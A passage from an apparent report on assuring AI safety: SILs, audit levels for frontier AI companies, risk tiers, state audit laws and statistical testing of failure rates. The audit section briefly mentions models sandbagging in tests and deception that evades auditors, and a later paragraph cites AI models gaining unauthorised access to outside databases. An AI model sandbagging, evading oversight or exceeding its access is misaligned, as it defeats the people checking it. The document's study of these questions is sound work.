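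It is reasonable to expect more rigorous development to produce fewer faults, but much harder to justify the claim that software developed for SIL 3 will be ten times as reliable as software developed for SIL 2. Testing could rarely verify that claim, since demonstrating SIL 4 from use alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. The hospital may be able to measure the failure rate instead of inferring it from how the supplier wrote the software, because its allowance is much looser and its assistant handles 100,000 orders a year.

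### IEC 61508's advice against AI

The software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI at SIL 2 or above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, explain that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical systems, and report that standards for railways, machinery and nuclear power have similar restrictions. ISO 26262 was the only safety standard they knew of that allowed AI, and only because it didn't mention AI.

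Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the advice more narrowly. Braband worked at the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe at the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They point out that the entry in the standard is about using AI to correct faults, and that the next entry advises against systems that reconfigure themselves while running. On their reading, IEC was worried about a control system responding unpredictably to a fault, and that concern would not extend to a system designed from the start to use AI for its main task.

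The standard's wording supports them, because it describes AI as rules that come directly from a specification, which is very different from a model that learns from data. However, the reasons Sovrano and Masetti give apply at least as strongly to learned models. Developers can't easily predict or explain the behaviour of a large neural network, whether it is correcting faults or drafting medication orders.

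### Using the same method for AI

Braband and Schäbe argue that engineers can set a SIL for an AI system in the same way as for any other. To determine a SIL, engineers treat the control system as a black box and consider what would happen if it behaved wrongly and what other safeguards exist. This analysis is the same whether the box contains a relay, a conventional program or a neural network. Only the method for showing that the system meets the level has to change.

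They expect that a nursing robot that gives medicine would need a SIL, but that an assistance system normally would not if a human can always override it. The hospital's assistant falls between these examples because a pharmacist can override every draft but misses 1 harmful draft in 5.

Braband and Schäbe propose assessing whether an AI system meets its SIL by treating the system as a statistical model with a known probability of error. Engineers would count its errors as random failures and divide the permitted failure rate between these errors and hardware failures. They would need to be able to predict the AI's overall error rate, but not its behaviour in each case.

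They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. The measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The system answers "left" if the measurement is at most z and "right" if it is higher. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, the two error probabilities are:

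- a "left" object classed as "right": 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)
- a "right" object classed as "left": Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

An engineer can move z to make the more dangerous error rarer, but this makes the other error more common. To reduce one error to 1 in 100,000, z must be about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean of the group being misclassified. In practice, the system must estimate the means and standard deviations from samples, which adds uncertainty.

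Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the distributions are normal. This assumption matters most for very rare errors, because few training examples will lie 4.3 standard deviations from the mean and the engineer has to rely on the assumed shape of the curve. Braband and Schäbe also show that summary statistics can mislead, using four well-known datasets that have nearly identical statistics but look very different when plotted. One dataset needs a different model, and another contains an outlier that distorts the result.

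Their method therefore requires an assessor to check that the model is correct and the training data are representative, and to find out how the system handles outliers. This is feasible for a simple classifier, but Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that more flexible models are harder to analyse. An assistant that writes medication orders may use a model with billions of parameters, and no assessor could check it against a scientific theory of prescribing. The hospital can use the black-box argument to choose a level, but the argument doesn't make that level achievable.

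### Error rates and unfamiliar inputs

Lohn examined how far AI was from meeting such levels in 2020. The best image classifiers still made mistakes in more than 1 in 100 uses, which corresponds to SIL 1 at best on the per-demand scale. The shortfall is far greater for a system in constant use. A classifier that processes ten images a second would have to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding target in aviation.

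These accuracy figures are old and come from difficult benchmarks rather than safety systems, but the conversion from errors per image to errors per hour still applies. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions an hour needs an extremely low error rate per decision to reach any of these levels.

Lohn tested the frequent criticism that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well on familiar inputs and collapses on unfamiliar ones. He altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring or darkening them, at ten degrees of severity each, and ran five image classifiers on the results without retraining them. Accuracy usually fell gradually, although some classifiers handled particular changes much better than other classifiers did.

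Earlier results from a speech recognition system called Deep Speech 2 were similar. On one set of clearly read sentences, it got 3.1% of words wrong, compared with 5.0% for human listeners. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong, compared with 11.8% for humans, but still got most words right.

Lohn therefore suggests a new kind of SIL that takes unfamiliar inputs into account. Assessors would sort inputs into bands by how far they are from the training data. For each band, they would estimate how often the system will meet such inputs and set an acceptable failure rate. The hospital could, for instance, set separate limits for routine prescriptions and for rare combinations of diseases. This is difficult because assessors must estimate how often the system will meet situations that its designers didn't anticipate.

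Lohn accepts that having the system detect unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person helps when a safe alternative exists, as it does in the hospital, where a doctor can write the order. A car without a steering wheel has no such alternative and must act even when it doesn't recognise the situation.

Lohn also considers certifying AI the way regulators certify human operators, with exams, supervised experience and a revocable licence. He calls this promising but not a near-term solution. Human operators differ from each other, which gives some protection against all of them making the same mistake. Hospitals that share an AI assistant lack that protection. However, because the copies are identical, assessors can test a single system in much greater depth than they could test every pharmacist.

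### Khlaaf's objections

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, sees two main obstacles to using SILs for AI. First, it is hard to determine the tolerable risk for each hazard, because AI systems can fail in new and unpredictable ways, and nobody can quantify these failures as engineers do for conventional control systems. Second, many of the techniques that give people confidence in conventional software do not work for machine-learning models, including formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) and static analysis (checking code for faults without running it).

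Improved versions of these techniques might still not be enough, because they assume that a system's design determines its behaviour. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns from data, so its behaviour also depends on the data. A developer could write the training software perfectly and still produce an assistant that recommends dangerous doses because the training data contained too few patients with kidney disease. Khlaaf suggests extending production excellence to cover where data come from and how developers process them.

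The second objection is more serious for the hospital than the first. The hospital's tolerance covers harmful orders of every kind, so it doesn't need a separate frequency for each type of mistake. But if no known set of development techniques leads to a given failure rate, a supplier can't claim a SIL on the basis of rigorous development.

Khlaaf disagrees with Braband and Schäbe about whether it helps to treat AI errors as random. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed randomly is technically infeasible and does not reveal the design problems that cause its failures. Braband and Schäbe need only a reliable overall error rate to compare with the permitted rate. A hospital deciding whether to keep using its assistant could benefit from that rate even without knowing the cause of every error. The developer, who has to fix the errors, needs the analysis that Khlaaf recommends.

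Khlaaf's own proposal starts by defining the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, which engineers of self-driving cars already call an operational design domain. This could specify the application, the users and the patients affected, and assessors would then look for hazards within those limits. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The proposal makes the hazard analysis more manageable, but leaves open how to estimate the probability of each hazard.

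### Levels based on consequences alone

Cox, writing for the OWASP AI Exchange, a project on AI security, adapts aviation's levels to AI and calls them AI-DALs. In place of the aircraft, crew and passengers, assessors consider the larger systems that depend on the AI, the organisation that runs it, and the people and society it affects. They assign a level from the consequences of a total failure:

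- AI-DAL A: physical harm, including death, or severe disruption to society, such as the collapse of legal or financial systems
- AI-DAL B: significant economic, social or emotional harm, or the failure of a critical system that depends on the AI
- AI-DAL C: lesser harm of these kinds, or the failure of a non-critical system that depends on the AI
- AI-DAL D: inconvenience to users or costs to the organisation
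- AI-DAL E: no impact

Assessors don't have to consider the probability of a failure or the type of attack that might cause it. Cox presents this simplicity as an advantage for regulators, who deal with many kinds of AI and rapidly changing threats. It also lets assessors assign a level without a complete list of failure modes.

However, the hospital's tolerance doesn't affect the assigned level. Because a wrong medication order can cause physical harm, the assistant would be AI-DAL A whether it produced 5 harmful drafts a year or 500. Cox considers any physical harm from an AI failure unacceptable, which conflicts with a tolerance of 1 seriously harmful order a year. Aviation also assigns levels by consequence, but it has detailed development requirements for each level. Cox leaves the equivalent for AI to future work, so the proposal can show which systems need the most scrutiny but not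 what their developers must do.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety systems. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It gives an example of a classification scheme based on how a system uses AI and how well existing methods can assure it. The first part of the scheme has six usage levels:

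| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Operates within a safety system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Operates within a safety system but cannot make automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety system, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety system, without such decisions |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
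| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it |

The second part has three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards don't. For Class III, no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. A neural network can include components from different classes. The software libraries that run it may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

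The scheme allows any class of technology at usage level D. At every other level, it has no suitable set of methods for Class III. It also assumes that the AI has finished learning before deployment at levels A to C.

The hospital's assistant best fits level C, which includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Each harmful draft is one more that the pharmacist's check has to catch. The fit is imperfect because the scheme is for electronic safety systems and the pharmacist is a person. If the assistant's model is Class III, TR 5469 has no adequate set of methods for it. An assistant that keeps learning from the pharmacist's corrections would also fall outside the scheme's assumptions for level C. The classification would not give the hospital a failure rate to compare with its allowance of 5 in 100,000.

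ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. The entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, describes rules for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard against AI failures, and for AI that helps to design safety functions. Developers would use these rules with existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

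The car industry addressed AI sooner. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 by assigning specific safety requirements to a vehicle's AI components. Engineers use the two together, so they still begin with the car's hazards and ASILs.

Elsewhere, developers can avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand what is happening. Its developers classify it as usage level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. A wrong prediction should therefore not prevent the shutdown, but it could mislead an operator deciding whether to evacuate.

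## Audit levels for frontier AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company, including its unreleased models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. A SIL, by contrast, applies to a safety function. At higher AALs, auditors see more of the company, check more of it directly and can be more confident in their conclusions.

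| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, safety documents, staff across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
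| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

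### What auditors can find at each level

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. They can switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and they interview a few key staff. This is enough to find glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, as well as dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests. The auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they would miss a system the company had not disclosed. They would also miss a capability that only appears after skilled prompting. In some other industries, work this shallow would not count as an audit.

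At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, test the model with all safeguards removed, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could. Auditors can catch sloppy safety work and companies that report only favourable results. But they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If either assumption is wrong, they may miss a serious problem.

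AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and they use records of computing power to check that it has not secretly trained a large model. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors. They are expected to detect most concealment, but not sophisticated deception by people who have compromised the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Several independent teams inspect sites without notice, dismantle sample hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Even at this level, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm.

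### Auditing the company or the system

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing whole companies because auditors can be right about the part they examined and still mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditors examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal model with more permissions.
- The company changes the settings after the audit, for instance by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter.
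- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on a model from a frontier developer, and an auditor reports that the developer's public chatbot has sound safeguards. The hospital gives the model different instructions, connects it to patient records and relies on it for a task the auditor never tested. The report could therefore be correct but give the hospital almost no information about dosing errors.

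A wider audit avoids some of these mistakes but introduces others. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that moving from a model to a full system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation that affect the final result. She thinks researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how an AI behaves outside the test settings.

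These doubts don't apply equally to every part of an audit. Auditors can establish whether a company followed its release procedure by reading records and interviewing staff, and more access makes that finding more reliable. Predicting how a model will behave in a hospital is much harder, and more access may not help enough. The AAL is therefore a better guide to how far readers can trust an audit's findings about the company's conduct than to how far they can trust its findings about future harm.

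### Why a tolerance does not give an audit level

Engineers can calculate a SIL from a tolerance, but the hospital can't calculate an AAL from its tolerance for harm, because an AAL grades confidence in an audit's finding, even an unfavourable one. A deeper audit makes the assistant safer only if someone acts on the results.

The findings are also in a form that a hospital can't compare with an allowance of 5 harmful drafts in 100,000. In one example of an AAL-2 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

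Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might, for example, be companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. They do not otherwise settle which level suits which system, but say the choice depends on the cost of the audit, the harm a wrong conclusion could do and the company's incentives to cut corners.

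### Matching the level to the cost of a mistake

The cost of a wrong conclusion can be quantified, here with invented probabilities. Suppose a company's system has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden defect, and auditors would find such a defect 30% of the time at AAL-1 and 60% of the time at AAL-2. AAL-2 costs about $550,000 more than AAL-1, taking $1 million for AAL-2 and the midpoint of the estimated range for AAL-1.

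Choosing AAL-2 raises the chance of finding a defect by:

0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.015, or 1.5%

The extra audit work pays for itself if 1.5% of the avoidable loss exceeds $550,000. The break-even loss is therefore:

$550,000 / 0.015 ≈ $37 million

The avoidable loss is the harm that people would prevent if the auditors found the defect. It is smaller than the total harm if the company would ignore the finding, or if users would discover the defect before it did much damage. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could delay a safe and useful product.

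A favourable report is weaker than it may look, even at AAL-2. If the auditors never report a defect that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a defect remains after they find nothing:

- after AAL-1: (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6%
- after AAL-2: (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

The deeper audit reduces the remaining doubt from 3.6% to 2.1%. Whether that is worth $550,000 depends on how much harm the defect could cause. It would not be worth it for a program that suggests film titles, but it almost certainly would be for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

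The best level also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that pays for the audit may bear only a small part of a $37 million loss if most of the harm falls on other people. It would then prefer AAL-1 even when AAL-2 would be better for society. This is a reason to give regulators or customers a say in the level.

### When the detection rates are unknown

The calculation needs three probabilities, all of which are guesses for a failure mode that nobody has listed. Auditors could estimate their detection rate by planting defects in a test system and counting how many a second team finds, but this only works for types of defect they have already thought of.

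The break-even loss is very sensitive to these guesses. This table keeps the 5% chance of a defect and changes only how much more likely auditors are to find it at AAL-2 than at AAL-1:

| Extra chance of detection at AAL-2 | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | $37 million |
| 10 percentage points | $110 million |
| 1 percentage point | $1.1 billion |
| None | No loss is large enough |

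The benefit might be small because AAL-2 auditors test for the same familiar dangers as AAL-1 auditors, only more thoroughly. But it might also be larger than 30 points, because AAL-2 auditors read records of past incidents and talk to staff across the company, and an engineer might mention a strange result that no standard test would have produced. If auditors never found such defects at AAL-1 but found half of them at AAL-2, the break-even loss would fall to $22 million.

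This uncertainty matters less for very large losses. If a hidden defect could cause $1 billion in avoidable damage, AAL-2 pays for itself by raising the chance of detection by at least 1.1 percentage points. For a loss of $50 million, the decision depends on numbers nobody has. The method is most useful when the potential harm is far above or far below the range of plausible break-even figures.

Going beyond AAL-2 should help with unlisted failures, because at AAL-3 auditors can investigate anything that seems odd without naming the problem in advance. However, Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-3 leaves room for weaknesses shared across the industry, including unknown flaws in the best methods for making models behave as intended. An auditor with full access to a company still can't check for a kind of failure that no researcher knows how to recognise. The higher levels mainly protect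 against companies hiding problems, and less against problems the companies don't know about.

### Risk tiers based on expected harm

Risk tiers connect more directly to a tolerance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how they might work for advanced AI, drawing on a meeting of experts at the University of Oxford. Risk managers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then place the system in a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". Some of a tier's safeguards apply to every system in it, while others are meant to move a system to a lower tier. If no safeguard can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the company should not deploy the system.

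In their example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. If expected harm alone decides the tier, these figures imply that a serious harm counts as between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one. Setting boundaries therefore forces people to reveal how they weigh different harms, which lets others dispute the weighting.

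The hospital could make its tolerance the upper limit of its acceptable tier. If its best estimate rose above 1 seriously harmful order a year, the assistant would move up a tier, and the hospital might respond by having a second pharmacist check high-risk drugs. An audit level would separately indicate how much to trust the estimate that put the assistant in that tier.

Estimating expected harm is hard, so Caputo and colleagues suggest a sequence of methods and say risk managers should use numbers where they can. They consider cyberattacks a promising case because cybersecurity has long experience of managing risk, and they expected AI to cause minor incidents before major ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that AI models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Risk managers can count such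 incidents, but a few are not enough to give a reliable rate.

When numbers are impossible, risk managers should write scenarios. A system belongs in the top tier if a scenario happens in full, and in a lower tier if only parts of it happen. For instance, the hospital might describe a year in which doctors stop questioning the assistant altogether. If doctors accepted most drafts without reading them, that scenario would have partly happened, and the hospital would have a reason to add safeguards. If scenarios also fail, risk managers should judge the system by what it is capable of doing.

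All of these methods require someone to think of the harm first. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to pose "unknown unknown" risks and want companies to keep looking for new risks, with repeated assessments from before training until after deployment. This gives a company several chances to correct its list of risks, but a system can still be placed in the acceptable tier because nobody knows what is wrong with it.

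### Developers' tiers

Companies have mostly started by tying safeguards to a model's capabilities, a method that Caputo and colleagues treat as the last resort. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as originally designed, call for stricter security and limits on use as a model becomes capable of more dangerous things. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

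Capability tests are relatively simple, and companies can use them without estimating how many attackers would use a model or how much damage they would do. But Caputo and colleagues point out that a model may be weak in the areas tested and strong in a neighbouring one. The tests also establish only a minimum level of capability, because a more skilled tester might get more out of the model. Auditors are more likely to underestimate a model this way at AAL-1 than in a deeper audit, and the developer might then apply the safeguards for a lower tier.

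Because developers' tiers say little about unreliable performance, the hospital would need tiers of its own, based on the harm its patients could suffer.

### What audit laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and annual audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train models. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of frontier models. They report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any failures and recommend improvements. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the report.

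Lawyers disagree about the scope of these audits. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on each company's frontier AI framework, the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. On that reading, an auditor would not have to check, for example, whether the company reported incidents on time.

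The auditor checks the company against the company's own framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company with very lenient thresholds could receive a favourable report for following them.

The Act defines catastrophic risk partly by severity. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no maximum probability, so it supplies only the severity half of a tolerance. It also excludes most of the harms that concern the hospital, since an assistant that harmed one patient a week would not cause a single incident of that size. The word "foreseeable" could exclude some failure modes that nobody has listed.

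A loss of $1 billion is far above the $37 million break-even loss in the invented example, which would favour AAL-2 or higher. But the Act doesn't mention AALs, and its payment rules fall short of AAL-3 because they allow the company to pay its auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the company beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the results.

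The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law relies on companies to design and disclose their own risk practices, but lets government bodies verify their claims. In September 2026, California added rules for auditors. One of the new laws, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

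SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Companies may still want to, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, courts can consider an audit as evidence, although it does not settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system, unless the injured person could show otherwise. A shallow audit would have been much more dangerous under that draft, because a mistaken certificate could have weakened an injured patient's case.

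Other measures are even less specific. Six technology companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR notes that the pledge is voluntary and that outside evaluators face conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

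Neither SB 813 nor the lawyers' accounts of the Illinois Act link the depth of an audit to a tolerance for harm. The earlier draft of SB 813 came closest by requiring certifying bodies to present a plan to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the legislature removed that wording. In Illinois, audit depth will depend largely on what auditors accept as good practice, which is still unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

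## Showing by test that a system is within its tolerance

The hospital can estimate how often its assistant produces harmful drafts by having pharmacists check a large number of drafts. An audit of the company behind the assistant would not reveal this rate. The hospital needs to know how many drafts the pharmacists must check before it can claim that the assistant stays within its allowance of 5 harmful drafts in 100,000 orders.

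### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each draft has the same small probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that n drafts contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. A clean run is good evidence against any value of p that would make such a run very unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

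After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The hospital's allowance is 0.00005 per order, so it must test 3 / 0.00005 = 60,000 drafts and find none harmful.

If the pharmacists find one harmful draft, the hospital can still make the claim after a longer test. The probability of at most one failure is e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. That requires about 95,000 drafts.

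Tests of this size are large but feasible. The hospital handles 60,000 orders in about seven months, and the assistant could work through old records much faster. Most of the work is checking the drafts. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each, 60,000 drafts take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Testing the tolerance directly would take three years, because the hospital tolerates 1 harmful order in 100,000 reaching a patient and would have to follow 300,000 orders.

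A good assistant can still fail the test. This table shows how often an assistant that produces only 1 harmful draft in 100,000, a fifth of the allowance, would pass:

| Harmful drafts permitted in the test | Drafts needed | Chance that this assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 126,000 | 87% |

The hospital should choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 60,000 drafts, finds a harmful one and then extends the test to 95,000, it gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

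95% confidence means that an assistant over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this assistant is within the limit, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the test.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

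### Failure rates too low to test

Testing becomes infeasible at the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

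Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. Engineers can test these systems in a reasonable time. For example, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The hospital's assistant is a little like this because it can draft orders faster than doctors need them. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

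*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failure, should expect a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. The observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to expect an even chance of another billion.

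Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this limit. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures was 289 units of running time, and the testing up to then had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but the testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair improves the program less.

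*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is enough only for everyday risks.

How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing they can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though later writers often cite them for one. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible since 1993, but doubts about the testing equipment and how results are judged then become the main limit on confidence.

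### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. The United States has 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

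That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about them.

Kalra and Paddock also note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, the hospital would need only about 14,000 clean drafts, but an assistant exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

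Waymo (2026) reports that its robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo had earlier reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week. If it has kept that pace, it passed the 275 million miles in the summer of 2026.

Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo's safety data show 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and about 50 for human drivers. Chance alone can't plausibly explain this difference, because three observed crashes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of up to about 7.8 over the same distance, or 16% of the human figure.

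The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death about 9% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not have shown with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's headline figure also combines deaths with serious injuries.

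The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so the results do not show how the cars would perform on motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. It also reports that the research was peer-reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities.

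None of this refutes Kalra and Paddock, because they asked what a developer could prove before selling the cars to the public, and Waymo collected much of its evidence by carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the roads. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the cars nor their use changes.

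### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations or a simple backup system that can stop the car. Bayesian inference lets them combine this evidence with test results. An assessor first describes how likely each possible failure rate seems (the prior), then updates it using the test results to get the posterior.

A prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and no assessor can justify all of those probabilities. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor who picks a convenient prior may get a reassuring conclusion that comes mostly from that choice.

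Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues began work on a more cautious method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". Many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

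Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind for driverless cars. Its inputs are:

- ε, the failure rate that the developers aimed for
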